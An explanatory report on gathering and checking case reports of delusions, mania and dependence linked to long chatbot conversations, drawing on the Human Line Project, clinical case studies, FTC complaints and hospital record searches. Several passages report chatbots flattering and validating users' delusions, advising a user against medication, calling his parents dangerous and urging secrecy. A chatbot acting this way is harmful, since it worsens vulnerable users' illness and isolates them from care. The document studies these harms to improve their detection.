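# Collecting and verifying case reports of harm from long chatbot conversations

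## What a case report is and why long conversations are hard to report

Some people have become delusional, manic or suicidal during weeks or months of conversation with an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT. Others have come to depend on the chatbot, or have lost jobs, money and relationships while using it. Most of the evidence about these harms comes from case reports. A *case report* describes one person's harm and whatever the reporter could learn about the chatbot use that came before it.

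*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, by the psychiatrist Østergaard (2026), describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and gradually began asking it about self-development and private matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. He came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement, and that he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT's replies kept confirming this. He contacted several politicians, then voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward, where staff gave him sedatives against his will. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

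Other reports describe different harms. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) lists suicidal crises, job loss, relationship breakdown and isolation alongside grandiose and paranoid beliefs. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people, some of whom had lost sleep or money or strained their relationships. Dependence is probably more common than delusion. In a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association (APA), 36% of psychologists said they had patients who were developing some dependency on a chatbot, while 15% said they had patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions. But journals and newspapers rarely report cases of dependence alone.

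One such account proves little, but in medicine such accounts have sometimes been the first evidence of harm. Reports of birth defects in babies whose mothers had taken the sedative thalidomide came before epidemiologists confirmed the link, and they led to modern pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of reports of harm from medicines after they go on sale. A Université de Montréal psychiatrist, writing in Stuff in April 2026, suggests that chatbots and mental health may be following a similar course. Harm is harder to establish from the chatbot reports, because thalidomide's limb defects were otherwise rare and were obvious at birth. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) points out that delusions occur at non-trivial rates in the general population anyway.

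### Delusion, psychosis and "AI-associated"

The American psychiatric manual defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not yield to conflicting evidence, as quoted in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). Psychosis is a broader syndrome, which the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* defines as a clinically significant distortion of reality, mainly through delusions or hallucinations. The press mostly uses the term "AI psychosis", which Nicholls and colleagues think overstates the clinical picture because the known cases centre on delusions and typically lack the hallucinations and disordered thought of the primary psychotic disorders.

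The choice between "AI-induced" and "AI-associated" matters more. AI-associated delusions are fixed false beliefs that appear or worsen alongside intensive chatbot use, and the term leaves open which caused which. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist who founded a research group on AI and mental health at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), prefers "associated." To explain why, he describes a patient in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026) who takes a lot of showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause. Heavy chatbot use could be the same kind of sign in some people.

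The looser sense is also more practical for gathering reports. Anyone who collected only "induced" cases would have to judge causation before accepting a report, and would turn away the ambiguous ones, which at present are nearly all of them. The same difficulty affects the narrower definition in *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), which reserves "AI-associated delusions" for beliefs that user and chatbot actively built up together. Such beliefs are reasonable to study, but the definition already assumes that the chatbot played a part.

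### A conversation as an exposure

A person who reports a side effect of a pill can usually name the product, the dose and the day they started taking it. A single bad answer from a chatbot is nearly as easy to report. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) mentions a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Someone reporting that case can quote a single piece of advice and name the chemical.

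Long conversations are hard to report compactly. Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs (the stored records of users' messages and chatbots' replies) of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,600 messages and 250 conversations per person. Some users had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within a few months, but the median conversation was 14 messages long. A person who submits one complete, unedited conversation has therefore usually reported a very small part of what happened.

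Even the start date is uncertain, because use that ends badly tends to begin as ordinary use. The question "When did you start using the chatbot for support?" may therefore have no true answer. Yang and colleagues found that their interviewees had often come to the chatbot for practical or creative work and only later turned to it for emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei calls this "relational drift" in Mills Rodrigo's *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (2026). The same article quotes an estimate from Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, a Canadian non-profit that collects stories of such harm. He estimates that only about five percent of the conversations behind his cases began with someone seeking therapy. The figure is rough, because his cases come from people who chose to submit them.

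The chatbot's behaviour also depends on what the user has already told it. The first version of ChatGPT could draw on roughly 3,000 words of conversation. Some current models can take in more than a million tokens (word fragments), and several keep a memory across separate chats. To test the effect of this history, Nicholls and colleagues had one researcher play a troubled user called Lee in a 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT, which ended with Lee believing that he could edit a simulated reality. They then gave five models the same test messages with no history, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond worse as the history grew, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more firmly. So if someone checking a report types the user's message into a fresh chat and gets a sensible answer, that shows very little about the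 answer the user got.

The product can also change during the course of a case. Pierre and colleagues describe Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who began using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep and came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through it. She was hospitalized, recovered, and returned to ChatGPT, which by then had been upgraded to GPT-5. She found the new model "much harder to manipulate". Three months after her first stay, she was in hospital again with the same delusion. A report that listed her exposure only as "ChatGPT" would treat two different models as one.

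Some changes happen much faster. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree), and began to withdraw it on 28 April. Anyone who chatted with GPT-4o every day that week used at least two versions that behaved differently under the same name. Providers sometimes release minor updates without announcing them.

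A conversation can also be harmful even if no single message is. Sarma tells UCSF Magazine about a colleague's patient who worries about her health and describes aches and pains to ChatGPT. It replies that they sound normal and lists symptoms that would call for a doctor. Each answer is fine on its own, but she asks the same question 20 times a day, and the repeated reassurance may be feeding her anxiety. A reviewer who searched her log for a harmful message would not find one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that risk can emerge over time through "subtle or evolving cues" and announces safety updates to address it.

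Finally, the person best placed to report the harm may not recognise it, whereas someone with a rash knows about it. Olisaeloka and colleagues include limited insight, in the psychiatric sense of not recognising that one is ill, among the features they describe, and it almost follows from the definition of a delusion. Østergaard's patient wrote to people in authority during his illness, but about his stock-market method. Relatives often notice much sooner that something is wrong, but they see the behaviour and seldom the messages.

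### The path of a report

A case goes through eight stages before it can support a firm conclusion: harm, recognition, reporting, coding, checking, pooling with other cases, signal detection and study. Cases or details drop out at every stage.

Hardly anyone writes down the circumstances while the harm is happening. Pierre and colleagues could report that Ms. A was short of sleep, took a prescription stimulant and had a long-standing tendency toward magical thinking because they took a careful history and read her chat logs. A relative who describes a similar episode a year later may not know such details. Somebody also has to connect the harm with the chatbot. Shaddy Saba, a clinical social worker at New York University, told Mills Rodrigo that clinicians who do not ask about AI use are "flying blind". If nobody asks, the case is recorded as ordinary mania, with no mention of the chatbot.

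Next, someone has to choose to send the account in, which makes it a *spontaneous report*. The Human Line Project had gathered almost 450 such stories by June 2026. Danish researchers instead found 38 patients by reading through psychiatric notes, so neither the patients nor their families had to come forward. Spontaneous reporting misses people who feel ashamed, people who never hear of the project, and people who have died without a relative who knows what they were typing. It also loses detail. Moore and colleagues made every question on their form optional and received some logs through the Human Line Project without demographics, so they knew the age and sex of only four of their 19 participants. They could not tell which model nine of the 19 had used.

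Coding turns an account into categories that someone can count. Moore and colleagues used 28 of them, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts", and had a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) apply them to every message. To see whether the labels were any good, they compared them with human judgments on 560 messages. The usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*, the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce:

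kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Here the model matched the human majority on 77.9% of messages, and kappa was 0.566. This implies that chance alone would have given about 49% agreement, so the model gained about 29 of the 51 percentage points available above chance. That agreement is moderate, and it varied widely between questions. Kappa was only 0.08 for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities. Coding also loses the slow build-up that distinguishes these conversations. The model saw each message with only the three before it, and in an excerpt that short, the woman with her 20 daily questions would seem well served.

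Checking an account means comparing it with something independent of the person who gave it, such as a log, a medical record or a witness. Often there is nothing to compare it with. The Montréal psychiatrist's team analysed 71 news articles about 36 mental health crises and found a reference to formal clinical or police records in only one case. Researchers may also exclude material for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Moore and colleagues set aside non-English logs and files that were hard to parse, such as images.

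When researchers pool cases, the main danger is overcounting. Some of Moore and colleagues' participants had already appeared in prominent news stories, and the team interviewed many of the same people for a companion study. A reader who added up the press reports, the chat logs and the interviews could count one person three times.

A pattern in reports that survives all this becomes a *signal*, meaning that it suggests a possible new harm and calls for a proper study. Separate clinicians saw Ms. A and Østergaard's student, neither of whom had earlier psychosis, become delusional during intense ChatGPT use. Their two cases are the beginnings of a signal. A signal doesn't give a rate, because the count of cases is only a *numerator* and a rate also needs a *denominator*, the number of people exposed. If the 450 Human Line stories were all the cases there are, the rate would be 45 per 100,000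 among one million heavy users, but fewer than one per 100,000 among 100 million. Augustin and colleagues note that the number of heavy users who come to no harm is unknown.

Studies are now starting. Sarma's group is inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to share their chat logs, and will compare the logs with the clinics' information about the patients' mental health. But a study takes time, and the chatbot may have changed before the study begins. Nicholls and colleagues included GPT-4o in their experiment because published cases had implicated it. They tested the May 2024 version, not the sycophantic one that OpenAI released and quickly withdrew a year later.

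## Reports from affected people and their families

Etienne Brisson started the Human Line Project in March 2025, while his uncle was still in hospital, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. The uncle had become convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks on a ward against his will. Brisson, a business coach, looked for help and found very little, so he searched Reddit for similar stories and invited the people who posted them to fill in a Google form, as he recalls in NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). In the first week he wrote to about 25 people and got around ten responses, six of which described a death or a hospitalization. He had picked these people because their posts resembled his uncle's case, so the high proportion of severe outcomes may not be representative.

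A support group formed alongside the form. It began as a Reddit chat and moved to Discord, where it has about 200 members. Some are recovering from what they call a "spiral", and others are relatives and friends. Allan Brooks, a founding member, is a corporate recruiter in Toronto who came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented mathematics that could break encryption. He told Futurism that the group supports people living with the consequences of such episodes and also tries to get people out of them. Defenders of AI trolled the early meetings, so the group now vets new members.

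The project supports people and works with lawyers on lawsuits against AI companies, including one that Brooks filed against OpenAI in November 2025. Its moderators also put members in touch with researchers and journalists.

Many people report their cases after seeing news coverage. James, now a moderator, was still trying to rescue a "sentient" ChatGPT from OpenAI when he read about Brooks in the New York Times and recognised himself. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by The Observer, describes Jim, a 51-year-old English sign-maker who had a psychotic episode after long conversations with the chatbot Grok. He learned of the Human Line from a headline months later, after he had recovered. People like James and Jim come forward because their experience matches one that a journalist has already described. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot for company is less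 likely to recognise themselves in these stories, which may be one reason the collection contains so many cases of delusion.

### The form

The project's website has one form for people reporting on themselves and another for people reporting on someone else. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers to both in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. The second-hand form has 13 items. About half cover basic facts such as age, country, chatbot and the reporter's relationship to the affected person, and only four deal with what happened.

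One of the four questions is "Did they express that the AI was conscious, alive, or a real person?", with the options yes, no and not sure. A mother who would never have thought to mention this has to consider it, and a "yes" could mean anything from a passing remark to a fixed conviction. Another is whether the person isolated themselves or withdrew from real-world relationships, with five possible answers from "Yes, significantly" to "I don't know".

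The next item is a checklist headed "What is the type of harm caused?" It includes events that any relative could observe, such as arrest, divorce and the loss of a job, a home or custody of a child, but also "Psychosis" and "Delusions", which are clinical judgments. It has a box for deaths but none for self-harm or attempted suicide. Raters found self-harm in four of the first-hand reports and in none of the second-hand ones. The heading also assumes that the harm was caused by the chatbot, which the reports cannot establish.

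Everything else has to go in the answer to a single free-text question about how the person's behaviour or emotions changed "after connecting with the AI". The form has no question about earlier illness, drugs, medication, sleep or bereavement, so most of what Ms. A's doctors recorded would be missing unless a relative volunteered it. It also has no question about how many hours the person spent with the chatbot or what the chatbot wrote to them.

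The form's wording can also lead to errors. The platform question has boxes for ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI, but someone reporting Gemini, Claude or Grok has to tick "Other" and type in the name. Relatives do not always know it. Jim's partner, for example, did not understand what or who "Grok" was. After two questions about the affected person, the next is "What is your gender?", which a wife reporting on her husband could answer for either of them. Morrin and colleagues give a male-to-female ratio of 11 to 5, but 74 of the 80 answers behind it come from second-hand reports. Unless the raters used the free text to correct for this, some of those answers may give the reporter's gender.

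The form is short enough for a distressed relative to finish in a few minutes. A full psychiatric history would probably put many people off.

### What the 185 reports describe

The project received 237 responses between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026, and removed identifying details before sending them to King's College London. Researchers there discarded blank responses, duplicates and accounts with too little detail, and kept 95 of the 137 first-hand responses and 90 of the 100 second-hand ones. Forty of the second-hand reporters were parents, siblings or other first-degree relatives, and 27 were partners. The rest were mostly friends, in-laws and former partners. Thirteen reports concerned someone under 18, and 12 of those came from the young people themselves.

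This screening is a reason for caution about the larger totals the project gives to journalists, such as 376 cases by April 2026. If those totals include unscreened responses, a similar screening would exclude perhaps a fifth of them. Even the screened set may count some people twice, because without names a researcher could easily miss that a son and his mother had each described the same episode.

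Two raters with clinical experience read each report and marked every feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. Morrin settled their disagreements. The published counts include only features whose final rating was "present".

On that basis, 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%) described delusions. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory ones, and the most common theme was that the AI was conscious (47). Morrin and colleagues suggest that the high number of grandiose beliefs might reflect chatbots' sycophancy, but the study has no comparison group of people who became deluded without a chatbot.

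The raters found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 reports with delusions, or 49%. This is probably an undercount. Relatives described delusions more often than affected people did, yet raters recorded validation in only 25.6% of all second-hand reports, against 37.9% of first-hand ones. This is probably because relatives rarely see the messages, and their form has no question about them. The researchers probably undercounted intensive use too, which they defined as chatting for most waking hours or in repeated sessions of at least eight hours. They found it in 42 reports, but the other 143 reporters may not have mentioned how long the sessions were.

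The most common social outcome was isolation, in 105 reports (56.8%), followed by relationship breakdown in 61 (33.0%). Thirty-nine people (21.1%) were hospitalized, 16 of them involuntarily, and 31 (16.8%) lost their jobs. Seventeen lost their homes, 11 divorced, nine faced arrest and five lost custody of a child. Eleven reports mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four second-hand reports described a death by suicide. Raters could identify recovery in only eight cases and continuing symptoms in 30, so most people's outcomes are unknown.

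The study also gives medians of 12 months of chatbot use and four months of symptoms. These medians mostly describe different people, because 59 of the 64 figures for length of use come from first-hand reports, while 67 of the 84 figures for length of symptoms come from second-hand ones. The eight-month difference therefore doesn't show how long people typically used a chatbot before falling ill.

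All these percentages are shares of people who chose to report harm, and Morrin and colleagues present them as preliminary signal detection, not as estimates of prevalence. The research team also has ties to both sides. Brisson is a co-author, although the King's researchers did the coding without him, and Morrin and his colleague Thomas Pollak declare research funding from OpenAI for other work.

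### How far the raters agreed

Before Morrin resolved their disagreements, the two raters agreed about delusions in 70.8% of the 185 reports and disagreed on about 54. Their kappa was 0.52, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The figure of 102 therefore depends to a fair extent on Morrin's decisions, and another adjudicator might have reached 90 or 115.

The raters were not necessarily careless. If a wife writes that her husband thinks ChatGPT is alive, nobody can tell from that sentence how firmly he believes it or whether he would listen to a counterargument, and the definition of a delusion depends on both. Morrin and colleagues give much the same explanation.

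Agreement was worse on whether the episode was the person's first mental illness, with a kappa of 0.35. The raters' final figure was 83 reports (44.9%), though they often could not agree on which reports to count. The figure is one of the study's most important findings because a reader could take it as evidence that chatbots make previously healthy people ill.

For harm to others, the raters agreed on 93.5% of reports, but kappa was only 0.27. Hardly any reports mention such harm, so two raters who nearly always marked "not mentioned" would agree about 91% of the time by chance. Agreement on the few doubtful reports matters more, and it was poor. The raters disagreed on about 12 reports, more than twice the final count of five.

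Both raters identified the same four reports of death by suicide, giving a kappa of 1.00. This agreement shows that the reports were clear, but the researchers could not confirm that they were true because they had no names to check against death certificates. The published agreement figures omit isolation, the most common outcome in the study.

### Why relatives report more

First-hand and second-hand reports differ greatly on some features and hardly at all on others. In the table, a positive gap means the feature was more common in second-hand reports.

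| Feature | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) | Gap in percentage points | Prompt on the second-hand form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | +53.9 | Own question and a tick-box |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | +37.9 | None |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | +28.9 | Tick-box for divorce |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% | +28.8 | Own question |
| First mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% | +27.3 | None |
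| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | +13.8 | Tick-box |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% | +2.2 | Tick-box |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | −45.8 | None |

Morrin and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people in the middle of a delusion lack the insight to report it. This fits the gap in loss of insight very well, because people can describe losing insight only after regaining at least some of it. It also fits when the reports were written. Raters found continuing symptoms in 24 of the second-hand reports but only six of the first-hand ones, and all eight recoveries were in first-hand reports, so many relatives seem to write while the person is still ill. Lost insight explains the gap in isolation less well, though someone who spends all day with an affectionate chatbot may not feel isolated.

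They also suggest that relatives report more severe cases, but the figures give this little support. Hospital admission is a reasonable measure of severity that leaves little room for interpretation, and the two groups barely differ, with 19 admissions in one and 20 in the other, including eight involuntary admissions in each. Suicidal thoughts and self-harm were slightly more common in first-hand reports. Relatives reported more arrests and job losses, but the differences are small. The relationships in second-hand reports may well have been more troubled, since 30 of the reporters were partners or former partners, and a partner has most reason to fill in the form when the relationship is failing. That would explain much of the gap in relationship breakdown even if the illness itself was no more severe.

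A third possible explanation is that the two forms have different questions. In the last row of the table, more than half of the first-hand reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, against fewer than one in ten second-hand reports. The main reason is surely that the second-hand form has no question about it. If leaving out a question can produce a gap of 46 points, adding one can plausibly produce a gap of similar size in the other direction. Relatives get two separate prompts about isolation, and unless affected people get equally strong ones, the 84.4% and the 30.5% do not measure the same thing.

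Beliefs provide a rough test of this. If lost insight or severity explained the differences, all the delusional themes should be more common in second-hand reports by similar margins. But religious themes were equally common in both groups, romantic attachment to the AI and a mission to save the world were nearly so, and conspiracy beliefs differed by about ten points. The belief that the AI is conscious differed by almost 29 points, and it is the only one of these themes with its own question on the second-hand form. For first-hand reports, the researchers recorded whether the *chatbot* had claimed to be conscious, which suggests that affected people answered a different question. The difference in questions explains grandiose beliefs less well, because they were more than twice as common in second-hand reports with no question to prompt them. Lost insight probably plays some part there.

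Differences in question wording probably explain much of the gap in reported isolation and in beliefs about AI consciousness, while lost insight better explains the gap in insight. Putting identical questions on both forms and finding cases where the affected person and a relative each send in a report would help test this.

Some of the combined percentages are best ignored. Morrin and colleagues report earlier mental illness in 32.4% of all cases, but this figure is too low because it combines first-hand accounts, whose writers had a reason to mention earlier illness, with accounts whose writers mostly did not. The first-hand figure of 54.7% is more informative. The 44.9% with a suspected first illness is too high, because an illness looks new when a relative doesn't mention an earlier diagnosis.

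### Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission

Americans can also complain about a chatbot to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. The complaints go into Consumer Sentinel, a database that law enforcement agencies share. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the agency does not respond to individual complaints but uses them to decide what to investigate and to warn the public about fraud.

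Journalists obtained two sets of these complaints through public records requests. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* draws on a year of complaints about ChatGPT, 93 in all, that the FTC released. Many had nothing to do with mental health, such as those about being unable to cancel a subscription or following bad advice on feeding a puppy. Gizmodo printed eight, and seven of them describe psychological harm to the writer or a relative. The eighth is from a self-described AI safety researcher who reports that ChatGPT admitted to being dangerous. Gizmodo gives no total for complaints of psychological harm, so seven out of 93 is a minimum. FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints against several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The two sets may overlap, so their totals should not be added together.

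Only one of the seven complaints is second-hand. A mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had looked for a phone number for OpenAI and found none. In one of the first-hand complaints, a Virginia resident in their early sixties described talking with the chatbot for several weeks about murder investigations and divine justice, then staying awake for more than 24 hours, afraid of being assassinated.

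Neither outlet could check any of this, because the FTC had removed the complainants' names. Even a detailed complaint may be unreliable. The most precise of the eight, from Washington, describes 71 exchanges over about 57 minutes on 11 April 2025, in which ChatGPT first assured the user that they were not hallucinating and later took it back. But the complaint ends by describing itself as "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT wrote at least part of it. If so, ChatGPT may have made up the figures.

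People who complain to an agency that deals with fraud may describe their experience in those terms, and several allege negligence or deception or demand compensation. One, from North Carolina, accuses the company of stealing more than 240 inventions and a "soulprint", and ends by asking for help and saying that they feel very alone. A clinician might want to know whether this person was delusional, but the person reported a theft, so searching the database for "delusion" would miss the case. In a first-hand report, someone who has lost insight may recognize that something has gone badly wrong but attribute it to something other than delusion.

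The FTC's files also include reports of harm from losing access to a chatbot, which the Human Line form handles poorly. One complainant in FedScoop's set, who had become attached to GPT-4o, reported that after OpenAI abruptly removed it, they shook uncontrollably, could eat only soup, and needed their psychiatrist to adjust their medication. The psychiatrist presumably has notes that could confirm this account, but journalists and researchers cannot ask for them because the complainant's name has been removed.

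## Reports from clinicians and searches of medical records

A clinician who reports a case has usually examined the patient and can recheck the notes, which nobody could do for the FTC's anonymous complainants. A few clinicians have published single cases in detail. Two research teams have searched hospital records for mentions of chatbots, and several organisations have surveyed clinicians about what they have seen.

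### Published single cases

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department with his partner and a friend. About a week earlier he had taken roughly 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms and 5 millilitres of liquid psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and beer. He had since slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it, and he had been talking intensively to GPT-4o. Doctors prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine, but he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. They detained him under the Mental Health Act and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over two weeks on the ward. His remaining symptoms cleared during a later six-week stay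 at a private hospital, even though he stopped taking olanzapine there.

He gave Shah and Morrin the transcript of a conversation that began after the drug use and continued until he was waiting in the emergency department. When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT replied that people with mania usually lose insight, and it treated his question as a sign that he still had his. It suggested that he might be "a prototype for what's next" and offered him branding advice for his revelations. But it also told him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. An angry partner would probably have remembered only the harmful replies, and a grateful user only the helpful ones. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are a more likely cause than the chatbot. They also cannot rule out that he had asked for encouragement in a separate chat they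 never saw.

The Danish student who thought he could protect Europe from tariffs had taken no drugs, which makes his case harder to attribute to other causes. His doctors nearly overlooked his use of ChatGPT. He told emergency staff that some of his ideas had developed while he was corresponding with it, but they did not ask further. About six months after his discharge, he read an article on AI and delusions in the newspaper Weekendavisen, whose reporters had looked for Danish cases and found none. He contacted the journalist, and his psychiatrist read the full chat log before giving an interview.

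His doctors had considered both a manic episode and a short-lived psychotic disorder, and they decided on mania once they saw from the log how grandiose his ideas had been. It also turned out that he had uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT three months before his admission, roughly a month before his family noticed a change in him. ChatGPT had urged him to keep his ideas from people who did not understand him, and he kept writing to it from the ward. The hospital's notes recorded that he was no longer psychotic when he left and that staff prescribed olanzapine. He later explained that he had still been psychotic but had known what to say, and that he never took the drug.

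Both case reports contain a good deal that the Human Line's form for relatives has no question about:

| Information | Shah and Morrin's patient | Østergaard's patient |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier mental illness | None, and none known in the family | None, and none in the family |
| Drugs | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, with amounts | Occasional alcohol only |
| Sleep | About 5 hours in six nights | About 8 hours a night, by smartwatch |
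| Other strains | Gambling debt, work, a parent's death | Thesis, serious illness in the family, a foot injury |
| Mental state on examination | Fixed grandiose delusions, rapid speech, no hallucinations | Grandiose delusions, racing thoughts, belief that the media were calling on him |
| Physical tests | Normal blood tests, no brain scan | Normal blood tests, heart tracing and neurological examination |
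| Chat log | One long conversation | Full log |
| Follow-up | Until after the second hospital stay | Seven months after discharge |

The entries on sleep show why such details matter. Lack of sleep can set off mania by itself, and Ms. A and the patient described by Shah and Morrin had both hardly slept. Data from the student's smartwatch make sleeplessness an unlikely explanation for his illness. But his family had noticed him sleeping less than usual on a trip, so a relative filling in a form might have reported that he was short of sleep.

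Only a handful of such reports exist, and they are not a random sample of cases. A clinician has to learn that the patient used a chatbot, think the case worth writing up and get the patient's consent. The most informative reports are possible only if the patient also kept the chat log and recovered enough to share it. The clinicians who write these reports tend to be interested in the subject already. For example, Østergaard had warned of delusions like the student's in a 2023 editorial, and Morrin settled the raters' disagreements about the Human Line reports.

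Other clinicians may treat similar patients for some time without knowing about their chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He had taken an antipsychotic for six weeks with little improvement before it emerged that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

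### Two searches of hospital records

A search of medical records can find cases that no clinician chose to write up, as long as someone typed the search term into the notes.

Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus University searched psychiatric records from the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. The records held about 10.7 million notes on the 53,974 patients who had contact with the region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each, which they had asked ChatGPT to suggest. The 22 terms turned up 181 notes from 126 patients.

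Two researchers then independently read these notes for signs that chatbot use might have contributed to a patient's symptoms, and discussed the doubtful ones until they agreed. They identified 38 such patients. The main problem was delusions in 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and an eating disorder in five. The other 16 fell into seven smaller categories, including mania, obsessions and anxiety. Privacy rules kept the researchers from publishing exact numbers for those categories. The student is probably not among the 38, since an ethics committee in a different region handled his case report.

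These patients had a wider range of problems than the people in the Human Line collection, where more than half of the reports describe delusions. Many people who report to the Human Line come to it through news stories, and people who use a chatbot to count calories or for obsessive checking have less reason to see themselves in these stories. The Danish researchers also recorded uses that forms for reporting harm do not collect. They found 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, for example to understand their illness or to feel less lonely, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

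However, the definition of harm was broad. The two assessors were told to include cases where a patient asked a chatbot about suicide methods, which some patients might otherwise have looked up with a search engine. The 38 are therefore patients whose notes are compatible with harm, which is all the researchers claim.

The other search took place at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians there had seen more patients with AI-related delusions and wanted to know how common they were. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched progress notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related keywords. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, so they could not find most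 of the harms in the Danish study, such as eating disorders or suicidal thoughts without psychosis. Two raters read what remained and threw out incidental matches. Out of 215,712 patients with 578,058 records, 73 were left, and the raters divided them into three groups:

- 28 patients had "AI psychosis", meaning that their notes described chatbot use that made their psychosis worse.
- 17 patients had used AI neutrally, for example to look for recipes.
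- 28 patients had delusions that involved AI, but their notes did not mention any chatbot use.

The raters agreed 86.1% of the time, and a third researcher decided the rest. Bergson and colleagues do not give a kappa. If both raters assigned cases to the three groups in about the same proportions as in the final results, chance would produce about 35% agreement and kappa would be around 0.79. The King's College London raters reached a much lower kappa, 0.52, on delusions. The tasks were different, and clinical notes are probably easier to classify than a relative's few sentences, because a clinician has already judged whether the patient is psychotic.

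Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users and eight of the 28 patients who had delusions about AI without documented use. Most of the patients with AI psychosis had been ill before, so the high share of first episodes doesn't show that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Sixteen had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. Only 11 had been psychotic before, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients must also have had a history of medication, although some charts may include drugs that doctors prescribed for the episode itself. Bergson and colleagues sorted the cases by the chatbot's role and found only three in which it seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person.

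Julia Sheffield, a co-author, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. This is plausible, but part of the difference may come from how clinicians take notes. They ask about recent events most thoroughly when a patient first arrives with psychosis, while a remark about recipes is more likely to come up in a routine appointment with a long-term patient.

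### How a keyword search goes wrong

The biggest problem is that clinicians often don't ask about chatbot use. In Denmark, only about one patient in 430 had a note containing any of the search terms. Half the patients were 27 or younger, and the search covered more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so it is very hard to believe that so few had used a chatbot. Even when a chatbot has shaped what a patient tells the doctor, the doctor may not record that in the notes. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, describes patients who arrive with their own diagnosis or a demand for a particular drug, based on ideas from a chatbot that the clinician doesn't know about.

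Searches can also miss cases because of the product names they use. The Danish researchers included no brand except ChatGPT, reasoning that it dominated the market and that people use its name for chatbots in general. Their search would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika, Gemini or "AI". Their published list of misspellings includes "ChatGBT" twice but omits "ChatGTP" as one word, which is an easy mistake to make. The Vanderbilt keywords included "AI" as well as "ChatGPT", according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. ChatGPT was the documented product in only 15 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis there, so a search for that name alone could have missed nearly half of them.

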